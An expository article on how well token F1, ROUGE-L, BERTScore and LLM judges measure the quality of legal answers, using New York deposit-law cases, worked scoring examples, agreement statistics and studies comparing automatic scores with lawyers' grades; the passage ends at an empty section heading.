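# How well F1, ROUGE-L and LLM judges measure the quality of legal answers

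## What a legal answer contains and what makes a score valid

Legal question-answering systems, most of which now run on large language models (LLMs), take a question in everyday language and answer it in prose. Checking these answers takes a lawyer's time, so developers usually score them automatically. They count the words an answer shares with a reference answer that a legal expert wrote or approved, or they prompt a second LLM to grade it. How far anyone can rely on the score depends on what a good legal answer contains and what the score is for.

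### The parts of a legal answer

A New York tenant paid a $20,000 deposit on a summer rental and moved out early, on 24 July 2020. On 13 August the landlords emailed him an itemized list of damage totalling $4,561.48, which they wanted to keep from the deposit. May they? The facts come from the Appellate Division, Second Department's *Cohen v Abruzzo* (2024), a decision of a state appeals court. A good answer would read roughly as follows:

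> No. The issue is whether landlords who send their itemized statement of damage late may still keep part of the deposit. Under section 7-108(1-a)(e) of New York's General Obligations Law, a landlord has fourteen days after the tenant vacates to provide an itemized statement and return the balance. A landlord who misses that deadline forfeits the right to keep any of the deposit. The tenant vacated on 24 July, so the deadline was 7 August. The landlords sent the statement on 13 August, six days late. They have forfeited their right to keep the $4,561.48.

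US law students learn this order as IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. A lawyer checking the answer goes through the same parts. The issue here is lateness, so an answer that debated whether the tenant really damaged the house would miss it. The answer should cite the rule's section number so that a reader can check it against the statute, which is on the New York State Senate's page *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*. The application consists of counting days. The conclusion should claim no more than the law supports. The appeals court refused to dismiss the tenant's claim but also declined to award the tenant judgment outright, so "the landlords' defence fails" is safer than "the tenant has won".

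Exact terms matter just as much. In *Reyes v Scherrer* (2026), the Appellate Division, Third Department, confirmed the fourteen-day rule, and the landlord had sent no statement at all. The tenant still lost, because the trial court had found that the disputed $600 was rent and not a "deposit". In *Pickens v Lane* (2023), in the Civil Court of the City of New York, the landlord missed the deadline and had to return $2,825. He then recovered more than $9,000 in lost rent and a broker's fee, because the statute takes away the right to keep the deposit but not his other claims. The tenant ended up owing $6,452.50. An incorrect answer telling her that the landlord had "forfeited his claims" would have differed from a correct one by only a word or two.

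German graders look for much the same things. The LLM judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, scores ten dimensions that follow German grading practice. Five match the parts above: the result, the issues, the legal basis, the application of the rule to the facts (subsumption) and the terminology. The other five are doctrinal knowledge, method, organisation, formalities and the weight the writer gives to each problem.

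### Defensible alternatives

Two good answers to the deposit question may share few words, since one writer may quote the statute and another paraphrase it. They may also differ in order, with one starting with the deadline and the other with the money. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam cases, observes that adequate full case solutions can likewise differ substantially in wording and still contain equivalent analyses.

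Good answers can also reach opposite results, each supported by a court decision. Suppose a landlord who never sent a statement sues the tenant for the cost of repairs. The reasoning in *Pickens* supports him, since he forfeits only the deposit. But in *Diaz v Cunningham* (2020), the City Court of Middletown refused repair costs partly because the landlord hadn't sent a statement and partly because the proof of those costs was weak.

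The same sentence of a statute can also be read in two ways. In *Mihalow v. Rane* (FindLaw), a July 2025 trial-court decision, the landlords had kept a $7,500 deposit to cover unpaid rent. They argued that the duty to send a statement applied only to deductions for repairs, and they could point to an appellate decision that referred to a statement "of the repairs". The judge disagreed, because a neighbouring paragraph lists unpaid rent first among the lawful grounds for keeping a deposit. Before that ruling, the landlords' reading was defensible. Broad standards leave even more room for disagreement. A landlord may charge only for damage beyond "normal wear and tear", and the *Diaz* opinion cites one earlier ruling that treated $2,500 of painting as ordinary wear and another that allowed a landlord $770 for painting, cleaning and repairs.

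Some contrary answers are indefensible. The trial judge in *Cohen* sided with the landlords, and the appeals court reversed him based on the express terms of the statute. Distinguishing a defensible contrary answer from an error takes legal knowledge, which comparing texts does not provide.

German examination law protects such departures as *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. According to Nagl (2026) in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. They may still give a weakly argued solution fewer points. The Thai Bar Council's scale, which *NitiBench+* (2026) reproduces, is harsher. It gives an essay with good reasoning 7 or 8 points out of 10 if the final answer matches the official one, and 2 to 4 if it does not. What counts as a good answer therefore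 depends partly on whose standard applies. A single reference answer records only one way to solve the problem, and Nagl, whose search ran to October 2026, found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative solutions.

### Three ways to score free text

An overlap score, such as token F1 or ROUGE-L, counts the words or word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. It takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question and the answer, usually with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a grade. A lawyer reads the answer with her own knowledge of the law and can recognise a sound argument that nobody foresaw, but lawyers are slow and do not always agree with each other.

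For years, legal benchmarks relied on multiple choice and other closed formats, or on overlap and keyword scores. LLeQA, a 2024 collection of everyday legal questions in French, used METEOR, an overlap score that also matches synonyms, but *GreekBarBench* (2025) points out that LLeQA never measured how well METEOR tracked expert opinion. This changed in 2025, when Fan, Ni and colleagues built *LEXam* from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. They rejected overlap scores and BERTScore, which compares words by their vector representations, because an answer can match the reference closely without reasoning correctly, or reason correctly without matching it closely. Instead, they used LLM judges to compare each answer with the professor's own.

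Many later benchmarks add a task-specific rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria written for one question. *PLawBench* (2026), which covers Chinese legal practice, is typical. Three legal experts graded responses to at least a tenth of the questions in each legal domain. *PLawBench* then chose as its judge the one of three candidate models whose grades correlated best with the experts'. According to Nagl, each test item, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time to build.

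### Validity and the three uses

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that early testers called a test valid for whatever it predicted, whereas current professional standards apply validity to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. We therefore can't say whether ROUGE-L is valid without specifying the use. For machine learning, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends stating the intended inference first and then collecting evidence for it.

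A law firm that scores two systems on 200 tenancy questions and buys the one with the higher average relies on four steps, following the measurement theorist Kane. Each score has to reflect the quality of that answer. The average on these 200 questions has to hold for similar questions, and then for the questions clients actually bring. The difference between the systems has to justify the purchase. Agreement between a score and lawyers' grades bears mainly on the first step, so even a firm with a perfect judge would have poor evidence for its purchase if the 200 questions were unrepresentative.

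Three uses come up again and again, and they make different demands.

- **Ranking systems.** The average scores must put the systems in the order in which lawyers would put them. The absolute level does not matter.
- **Estimating how often a system is right.** The level matters here. If a judge accepts 85% of answers and lawyers would accept 70%, the estimate is wrong even if the judge ranks every system correctly.
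- **Accepting a single answer.** A firm that sends an answer to a client because it scored well needs the score to be right about that answer. The costly error is a false pass, an answer that the automatic grader accepts and lawyers reject.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper on LLM judges, distinguishes random measurement errors, which vary from answer to answer, from systematic ones, which shift scores in the same direction. Averaging scores over many answers tends to cancel out the random errors but not the systematic ones.

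### Correlation, kappa and ICC on four answers

The usual statistics give different results for the same systematic error, as an invented example shows. A lawyer and an LLM judge grade four answers on the 18-point scale of German law exams, where four points are enough to pass. The judge gives every answer three points more than the lawyer.

| Answer | Lawyer | LLM judge | Lawyer's verdict | Judge's verdict |
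|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | fail | pass |
| B | 3 | 6 | fail | pass |
| C | 7 | 10 | pass | pass |
| D | 8 | 11 | pass | pass |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's r compares each grade with that grader's own average, so it doesn't change when one grader scores every answer higher by the same amount. Spearman's rho uses only the order of the grades. Both equal 1 here, the highest possible value.

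Cohen's kappa takes the agreement between two graders and subtracts what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge and the lawyer give the same pass or fail verdict on C and D, half of the answers. The judge passes every answer and the lawyer passes half, so the agreement expected by chance is also one half, and kappa is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. The judge's verdicts don't help predict which answers the lawyer would fail.

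Weighted kappa uses the points themselves and penalises large gaps more, and most studies square the gaps. The lawyer's and the judge's grades differ by 3 points on every answer in the table, so the average squared gap is 9. If the grades were paired at random, it would be 22. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 9/22, or about 0.59.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. The variance between the answers is 8.67 and the variance between the two graders' averages (5 and 8) is 4.5, so the ICC is 8.67 / (8.67 + 4.5), or about 0.66. A second version of the ICC ignores differences in the graders' average severity and would give 1 for the same grades, so a reported ICC is hard to interpret unless the study names the version.

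So the same judge on the same answers scores 1, 0.66, 0.59 or 0, depending on the measure of agreement. Nagl uses the same three-point gap to point out that, even with perfect correlation, such a gap can decide between pass and fail, though it doesn't affect a ranking. The ranking is safe only if the judge's scores are too high by the same amount for every system. The gap also matters when choosing a judge. *PLawBench* based its selection on correlation, which cannot reveal that a judge's scores are uniformly too high.

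Some LLM judges correlate well with human graders but don't agree with them as closely as humans agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study from outside law, tested 54 LLM judges, and 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human graders. Only 27 of those still counted as human-level when their kappa was compared with the kappa between humans, which averaged 0.801.

Kappa depends on how many answers pass. If lawyers fail 5 answers out of 100 and an LLM judge fails 5 different ones, the two agree on 90 answers, but kappa is slightly below zero. That low score is appropriate for anyone looking for false passes, since the judge passed all 5 answers that the lawyers failed.

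### Single answers and whole systems

Any of these statistics can describe agreement on single answers or agreement on whole systems. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the definitions for correlation. Let *m* systems answer *n* questions, and let X hold the human grades and Y the automatic scores. Answer-level correlation takes each question in turn, correlates the two sets of scores across the systems, and averages the results:

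r(answer) = (1/n) Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

System-level correlation first averages each system's scores over all questions and then correlates the averages:

r(system) = C(X̄, Ȳ)

Here C is a correlation such as Pearson's r. The second figure is usually higher, because averaging cancels random errors. It is also computed from few data points, since ten systems give only ten pairs of numbers, however many questions they answer.

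How well automatic scores match human judgments also depends on the kind of answer. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl et al., 2025) found that overlap scores matched human judgments surprisingly well on short factual questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Most of the reference answers were short noun phrases, often names, which are easy to score by overlap. On summaries, which are closer in length to legal answers, *References Matter* (2025) reports weak or no correlation between automatic metrics and human ratings of single texts, and generally higher correlations at system level on the older of its two datasets.

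Legal data also show a split between agreement on rankings and agreement on single criteria. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal consultation and exam questions, three legal experts scored responses to 50 questions. Nagl lists a Kendall's tau of 0.80 between the experts' ranking of the models and the LLM judge's, which means that they put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. On single rubric criteria, kappa was 0.59. The two statistics are not on the same scale, but a kappa of 0.59 means that the judge may still get many individual verdicts wrong even when it ranks the models well.

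An accurate pass rate can hide wrong verdicts in the same way. Suppose lawyers accept 70 of a system's 100 answers and an LLM judge also accepts 70, but the lawyers rejected ten of the answers the judge accepted. The judge's pass rate matches the lawyers' exactly, yet one in seven of the answers it accepts should have failed.

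## How token F1 and ROUGE-L score a legal sentence

Token F1 and ROUGE-L both range from 0 to 1, and neither accounts for what the words mean or which ones are essential to the legal rule. A one-sentence example shows which errors lower the scores. The reference is a simplified version of the New York deposit rule: "The landlord must return the deposit within 14 days."

### Token F1

Token F1 became a standard score for question answering through *SQuAD* (2016), a set of reading-comprehension questions whose answers are short passages from Wikipedia articles. A system that answers "monsoon trough" when the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" deserves most of the credit, and F1 gives it partial credit. The calculation has four steps.

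1. Normalise both texts. The usual script, which *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026) spells out, converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation and the English articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. The words that remain are the tokens.
2. Count the shared tokens, ignoring their order. A word that occurs several times counts as often as it occurs in both texts.
3. Divide the count by the number of tokens in the answer to get precision, and by the number of tokens in the reference to get recall.
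4. Take the harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a very long or very short answer can't score well on the strength of one of them. The formula also simplifies to something easier to do by hand:

F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (answer tokens + reference tokens)

The reference has 9 tokens, counting articles. If a system answers, "The landlord may return the deposit within 14 days," it is wrong because it turns a duty into a choice. The answer also has 9 tokens and shares 8 of them with the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all 8/9, or 0.89.

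Another system correctly answers, "The tenant gets the deposit back in two weeks at most." This answer has 11 tokens and shares 3 of them with the reference: "the" twice and "deposit" once. Precision is 3/11, recall is 3/9, and F1 is 6/20, or 0.30.

Removing the articles, as the usual script does, makes the result worse. The wrong answer now shares 6 of 7 tokens and scores 0.86. The right answer shares only "deposit" and scores 2/16, or 0.125. Two papers that report "token F1" may therefore have calculated it differently, so each should state its normalisation.

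When a question has several reference answers, the script scores the answer against each and keeps the highest result. *SQuAD* had at least three answers per question in its development and test sets, but one person's answer scored against the others still averaged an F1 of only 86.8%, mostly because people included or left out inessential phrases. A legal benchmark with a single reference answer can't reduce the effect of such differences by taking the highest of several scores.

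### ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 as a package for scoring machine-written summaries against human ones. ROUGE-L, one of its scores, replaces the count of shared tokens with the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A program finds it by comparing ever longer beginnings of the two texts. Let L(i, j) be the LCS of the first *i* words of the reference and the first *j* words of the answer:

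- if word *i* of the reference equals word *j* of the answer, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1;
- otherwise L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

The last cell of the table holds the LCS of the full texts. Precision is the LCS divided by the length of the answer, recall is the LCS divided by the length of the reference, and the general formula for combining them is

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

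With β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, and a higher β gives recall more weight. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agent for Trustworthy Legal Question Answering in Judicial Forensics* (2025), a study of Chinese legal questions, sets β to 1.2 because legal answers should be complete. It also computes F1 over characters instead of words. Setting β to 1.2 would raise the right answer's score in the example above only from 0.30 to 0.31.

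For the wrong answer, the LCS is "the landlord … return the deposit within 14 days" (8 words), and ROUGE-L is again 0.89. For the right answer, the LCS is "the … the deposit" (3 words), and ROUGE-L is 0.30. Token F1 and ROUGE-L differ only when the shared words appear in a different order, as in the fourth row below.

| Answer | In law | Token F1 | Token F1, no articles | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
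| The landlord may return the deposit within 14 days. | wrong | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| The landlord must not return the deposit within 14 days. | wrong | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The landlord must return the deposit within 40 days. | wrong | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Within 14 days the landlord must return the deposit. | right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The tenant gets the deposit back in two weeks at most. | right | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.30 |

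Changing the word order of a legal sentence may or may not change its meaning, and ROUGE-L cannot distinguish the two cases. It lowers the score of the harmless rearrangement in the table by a third. If the reference were "The landlord owes the tenant the deposit" and the answer "The tenant owes the landlord the deposit", token F1 would be 1.00 and ROUGE-L 0.71, so ROUGE-L would score the reversed debt higher than the harmless rearrangement.

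### Legal errors that cost one word

The table shows the problem with modal verbs and negation. "Must not" scores higher than "may" because the added word lowers precision slightly and leaves recall at 1. The penalty shrinks as the text gets longer. In a 100-word answer that otherwise matches its reference, writing "may" for "must" lowers the score by 0.01.

Leaving out an exception also lowers the score only a little. In *Pickens v Lane*, the landlord lost the deposit but kept his claim for lost rent. If the reference is "A landlord who misses the deadline forfeits the deposit but keeps other claims" and the answer stops after "deposit", the answer scores 0.82, even though it misleads a tenant about what she may owe. If the same four words were missing from an answer that otherwise matched a 100-word reference, the score would be 0.98.

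A wrong article number also counts as one wrong token. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a Korean benchmark that reports token F1 on free-text answers, gives an example about a forged official document. Person B forged it and faces up to ten years in prison under Article 225 of the Criminal Act. Person A used it and faces the same maximum under Article 229. The reference answer has 59 words in English translation. Changing 229 to 239 leaves token F1 at 0.98. Swapping the two articles, so that each person is punished under the wrong one, leaves token F1 at 1.00 because the answer still contains the same words, and lowers ROUGE-L to 0.97.

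Normalisation also adds errors. A script that removes English articles deletes the "A" from "Person A". A script that deletes punctuation turns "7-108(1-a)(e)" into the single token "71081ae", which does not match "7108", the token for the correct but less detailed citation "7-108". The common Python package rouge_scorer replaces punctuation with spaces instead, so "7-108(1-a)(e)" becomes five tokens, and a wrong section such as "7-103" gets credit for matching the 7.

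Only some legal terms are interchangeable. "The landlord must refund the deposit within 14 days" is as good as the reference, but "The landlord must return the rent within 14 days" is not, and the difference between a deposit and rent was central to *Reyes v Scherrer*. Both sentences score 0.89, because metrics that count matching words penalize every substitution equally. Legal experts who grade answers check terminology because a wrong term can change the legal meaning.

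### Long answers and borrowed phrases

A good legal answer gives reasons, but the reference answer may be only one line long. A 100-word answer that contains all nine words of the deposit reference gets a token F1 of at most 18/109, or 0.17, while the one-line answer with "may" gets 0.89.

Studies outside law have measured how answer length affects these scores. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the prompt for answering questions about long conversations. Average F1 rose from 18.7% to 52.9%, which the study attributes entirely to shorter answers. That gain is larger than many differences between systems, so a ranking by token F1 can depend on which developer asked for short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE's most frequent error was marking correct but wordy answers wrong. Answers longer than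 100 tokens consistently scored below the study's threshold of 0.3 for a correct answer. At that threshold, the deposit answer would fail once it passed 51 words, however accurate it was.

One possible remedy is to report recall alone, since answer length affects ROUGE-L's precision and F1 but not its recall, as *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out. But recall doesn't penalize hedging or added errors, so "The landlord must or may return the deposit within 14 or 40 days" has a recall of 1.

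*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) gives a worked ROUGE-L example with recall of 100%, precision of 59.09% and F1 of 74.29%. Those figures fit an answer of 22 units that contains all 13 units of the reference. The score would be the same whether the nine extra units were a helpful explanation or a false statement of law.

Repeating the reference's phrases can raise the score of a wrong answer. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) describes an inaccurate answer about the Apollo 11 mission that gets a high ROUGE score because it repeats most of the reference's phrases. Legal answers are especially prone to this, since the system and the author of the reference usually quote the same statute and restate the same facts. Suppose the reference says, "The landlords missed the deadline and have forfeited the deposit." An answer that says, "The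 landlords met the deadline and have not forfeited the deposit" reaches the opposite conclusion but still scores 0.86. Most of the words the two sentences share come from the question, so any system would repeat them.

### Where counting is enough

*SQuAD* used token F1 to score extraction. Token F1 remains a reasonable test for extraction, but only when the task has one accepted wording, or a short list of them, and the units counted are the ones that matter legally. *CUS-QA*'s good results on short factual answers are consistent with this.

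Overlap scores are easy to interpret when the task is to find a clause in a contract. *All for law and law for all* (Keisha, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested search methods on contracts and privacy policies in which legal experts had marked the passages that answer each question. Precision was the share of the retrieved text that the experts had marked, and recall was the share of the marked text that the system retrieved. If the relevant clause has 200 characters and the system returns a 500-character passage that contains it, recall is 1 and precision is 0.4. A lawyer gets the whole clause but has to read two and a half times as much text as necessary.

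Counting also works for citations if the unit is the whole citation. Lee and colleagues compare the set of provisions that a system retrieved with the set an answer needs. A system that returns Articles 225, 229 and 231 when only 225 and 229 were needed has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80, and it fails the stricter exact-match test. A wrong article now counts as a whole wrong unit instead of one wrong word in 59. The best system in the study reached an F1 of 59.41 and an exact match of 26.99 out of 100, so it found exactly the right provisions for about 27% of the questions. These scores don't measure whether the answer applied the provisions correctly.

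Dates need a common format before they are compared. In an example from *RecMem* (2026), the reference reads "16 March, 2023" and a correct answer of "2023-03-16" gets an F1 close to 0. A script that converts both dates to the same form and tests for equality solves this. It should also convert "fourteen" to "14" and "two weeks" to days.

ROUGE-L is a poor measure of verbatim quotation. If a system must quote a 100-word section of a statute and changes one word, it has misquoted the statute but still scores 0.99. An exact comparison that lists the differences takes as little compute and shows the changed word.

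Some developers apply this idea to full answers by checking the risky elements one at a time. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) scores six things separately. Keyword rules check whether the answer keeps the statute's citations, its "shall", "may" and "must", its exceptions and thresholds, and its procedural steps. An LLM judge checks the conclusion and whether the cited passage supports the claims. Separate scores prevent eight correct words from hiding a wrong one. But the study's human evaluation did not validate the automatic scores, and the keyword rules worked only on answers in English, so the design is promising but not yet a tested replacement.

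### BERTScore

BERTScore was meant to cure the paraphrase problem. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, start from the reference "people like foreign cars". Older overlap scores prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", and so does token F1, by 0.44 to 0.25. BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity:

1. A language model such as BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the sentence around it.
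2. The cosine similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.
3. For recall, each reference token takes its highest similarity to any token of the answer, and the score averages these maxima. For precision, each answer token does the same with the reference.
4. F1 is again the harmonic mean.

In symbols, with *x* for the vectors of the reference and *y* for those of the answer, recall is

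R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on machine translation and image captions, where it matched human judgments better than the older scores. In the deposit example, it would probably give some credit for "gets back" in place of "return" and "two weeks" in place of "14 days".

Changing "must" to "may" still barely lowers the score, for two reasons. First, the score is an average over all the words. If the vectors for "must" and "may" had a similarity of 0.8 and the other eight words matched perfectly, recall would be 8.8/9, or 0.98. Second, BERT learned mainly by predicting words hidden from a sentence, so words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors, even if they have opposite legal effects. Both verbs fit in "The landlord ___ return the deposit". *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives a similar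 example with negation, where the Czech sentences for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" are likely to get a high similarity.

BERTScore has an option that weights rare words more heavily, which can backfire for legal text. The weight of a token is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If nearly every reference in a test set contains "must", its weight is close to 0, so the word that creates the duty would barely affect the score.

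BERTScore is also poor at detecting changes in numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on financial sentences in which only the figures were changed. Sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% revenue increase received a similarity of 0.97. The paper attributes this to the model splitting figures such as 3.56 into separate pieces, and to the matching step pairing "4" with "40" because they look alike. Given a slightly altered figure and a heavily altered one, BERTScore ranked the slight change closer to the original in 83% to 92% of cases. When the two pairs came from different sentences and the changes followed fixed rules, such as shifting a date, it ranked them correctly only 48% of the time, which is about chance. A version of the model trained on financial documents did no better. Legal answers contain similar figures, such as time limits, amounts and section numbers, so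 there is little reason to expect legal training to help.

Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them so that randomly paired sentences average zero, but note that this makes the numbers easier to read without changing any ranking. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) scored 737 free-text answers from each of 15 models on a benchmark of Colombian law, and the models' BERTScores ranged only from 0.699 to 0.717. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B tied at 0.712, although two LLM judges, comparing the answers with expert references, rated average correctness at 0.447 for Gemini and 0.340 for Qwen. Gemini was also more accurate on the benchmark's separate multiple-choice questions, at 0.905 against 0.672 for Qwen.

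### LexFlip: from "doit" to "peut"

The deposit sentence is a single invented example, but *LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) tests the same weakness systematically, using two Quebec statutes in French, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. Each item pairs a sentence from a statute with a copy that has one small edit changing its legal force. The best-known edit replaces *doit* (must) with *peut* (may). Others replace *peut* with *doit*, drop a negation, multiply an amount by ten, exchange "before" and "after", or swap the insurer and the insured. The set has 373 pairs, and in 310 of them the edit plainly changes who is bound, what is covered or how much. On average, the two sentences in a pair share 93% of their distinct words.

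Baral scored each original sentence against itself, against its edited copy and against an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. The measure of interest is how far the score falls for the edited copy, as a share of the fall from the identical sentence to the unrelated one:

margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

The margin is near 0 for a scorer that only counts words and 1 for one that rates the edited sentence as low as an unrelated one. The margin divides the drop in score by each scorer's own range because a drop of 0.02 would be large for a score that only moves between 0.95 and 1.

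| Scorer | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2, a French model) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Share of distinct words in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Two-way entailment model | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |

BERTScore fell by even less than the plain word count. Baral tested seven scorers based on vector similarity, and all had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. All seven ranked the identical sentence above the edited copy every time, so they would have scored perfectly on a test of ranking alone.

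An entailment model estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Baral ran it in both directions and kept the lower result. This suits modal verbs well because "the landlord must return the deposit" implies "the landlord may return the deposit", but not the reverse, so a one-way check could miss a change from one to the other. In the full set, the one-way versions had margins of only 0.424 and 0.473.

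The LLM judge, DeepSeek's chat model, gave the edited sentences an average of 6.69 points out of 10. It was instructed to deduct one point for each legal error, which limits the penalty for an edit that reverses a rule with a single word. With a bare instruction that left out the list of error types, the margin rose to 0.687, slightly above the entailment model's. The judge gave 4.72 points when *peut* ("may") replaced *doit* ("must") and 8.02 when *doit* replaced *peut*, though both edits change the law and wrongly adding a duty is at least as serious for the person affected as wrongly removing one.

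The margins in the table, including 0.022, 0.370 and 0.670, are averages over all 373 pairs, not just those with the *doit*-to-*peut* edit. That edit accounts for 82 pairs and had an average margin of 0.241 across all 13 scorers. The reverse edit accounts for 111 pairs and averaged 0.167. A dropped negation was the easiest edit to detect, at 0.333, and swapping the insurer and the insured was nearly the hardest, at 0.035, but these two averages come from only 21 and 14 pairs.

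The result for BERTScore is convincing because it follows from how the score works and held for every similarity scorer tested. The entailment result is weaker. Baral did not include harmless paraphrases, so it is unclear whether the entailment model would also have marked down "refund" for "return". The edits, mostly negations, modal verbs and quantifiers, also resemble the examples used to train entailment models. Baral had no lawyers rate the pairs and assumed that each edit changes the law. That is hard to dispute for *doit* and *peut* but less certain for the 63 pairs outside the main group.

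The test was also designed for simplified clauses, which should say neither more nor less than the original, but a legal answer usually says more than its reference. Two-way entailment, which did best on LexFlip, would mark down a tenant's 100-word explanation because its facts and reasons do not follow from a nine-word rule. It would therefore have the same length problem as token F1 unless someone first split the answer into separate claims.

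## Overlap scores compared with lawyers' grades

LexFlip shows that an overlap score can miss a reversed rule. It doesn't show how often this matters in practice, because systems rarely copy a reference perfectly except for one wrong word. A better test compares overlap scores with legal experts' grades on texts that systems actually wrote. Few studies have done this, and most used summaries or drafted documents instead of answers to questions. Agreement between scores and grades was mostly weak on those texts, but much stronger on German exam case solutions, which are closer to legal advice.

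### Summaries of court decisions

In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), three law experts scored 35 summaries from 0 to 5. Seven algorithms had each summarised the same five Indian court cases. According to Nagl, the experts' scores correlated with ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21 and with BERTScore at 0.07. The study had picked algorithms with fairly high ROUGE-L scores, so those scores varied little, which tends to lower correlations. With 35 summaries, a correlation of 0.2 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

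The correlation was similar in a larger sample of Swiss headnotes. Judges and clerks of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court write these short statements of the legal points a decision settles in German, French and Italian. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge*, Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues (2024) had two professional lawyers grade 189 machine-written headnotes, three for each of 63 test items. The lawyers compared each one with the court's own headnote and gave it one to three points on each of five criteria, including accuracy, completeness and the legal articles cited. The Spearman correlation between ROUGE-L and the lawyers' scores was 0.26. Nagl reports the same correlation for an LLM judge using the same criteria.

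This tie may be due as much to the lawyers' scores as to ROUGE-L. Rolshoven and colleagues used the two lawyers' time to cover all nine language combinations and did not measure how far the lawyers agreed, so the noise in the scores is unknown. The lawyers also graded headnotes from only the best model in each of three categories, on a coarse scale.

The averages for whole systems show a clearer problem. Rolshoven and colleagues trained seven small models on the court's own headnotes and compared them with four large models that had seen a single example. DeepSeek-R1, one of the large models, ranked first with the LLM judge but eighth of the eleven on ROUGE-L. The best of the trained models, Qwen2.5 14B, ranked first on ROUGE-L and fifth with the judge. Among the seven trained models, the two rankings were the same except that two adjacent models were swapped. Training on the court's headnotes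 teaches a model the court's phrasing, which raises its ROUGE-L whether or not the law is right. So a developer who compares a model trained on the reference texts with one that wasn't can expect the trained one to score higher on ROUGE-L.

A German study shows what overlap scores detect and what they miss. Germany's Federal Court of Justice publishes many of its judgments with guiding principles (*Leitsätze*), short statements of the law it has applied. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of generating them. One was an algorithm that copied two sentences from the judgment. The other two were versions of a language model trained on the court's own guiding principles, one of them with statutes, courts and other legal entities marked in the text. Five legal professionals checked the results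 for 60 judgments. Three of them reviewed each judgment's results, and the majority decided.

| | Copied sentences | Trained model | Trained model, entities marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ROUGE-L (762 judgments) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Covers at least three quarters of the legal points | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| No error in the legal reasoning | 85% | 82% | 80% |

The summaries with the higher ROUGE-L covered more of the court's points but contained no fewer legal errors. The difference in correctness, 85% against 80%, is only three summaries, so that ranking could easily be chance. Steffes and colleagues describe one kind of error in which a duty is stated correctly but assigned to the wrong party, like the reversed deposit debt.

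In one summarisation study, overlap scores did agree closely with human rankings of systems. In *CourtPressGER*, Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues (2025) had ten systems based on language models write press releases about decisions of Germany's highest courts. For 14 cases, three annotators, including a licensed attorney, ranked these releases and the court's own without knowing who had written them. The court's release consistently came first. Across the ten systems, the published averages give a Spearman's rho of 0.90 between the annotators' ranking and ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words much as token F1 does, and 0.94 between the annotators' ranking and the study's LLM judge.

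Most of that agreement comes from separating strong systems from weak ones. Four of the ten systems had almost the same ROUGE-1, between 0.357 and 0.363, but the annotators gave them average ranks of 2.7, 3.0, 5.4 and 6.9. Among the six systems with the highest ROUGE-1, rho falls to 0.60. The annotators saw only 14 cases, which Nagl and colleagues consider too few for statistically significant conclusions.

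### Drafted documents

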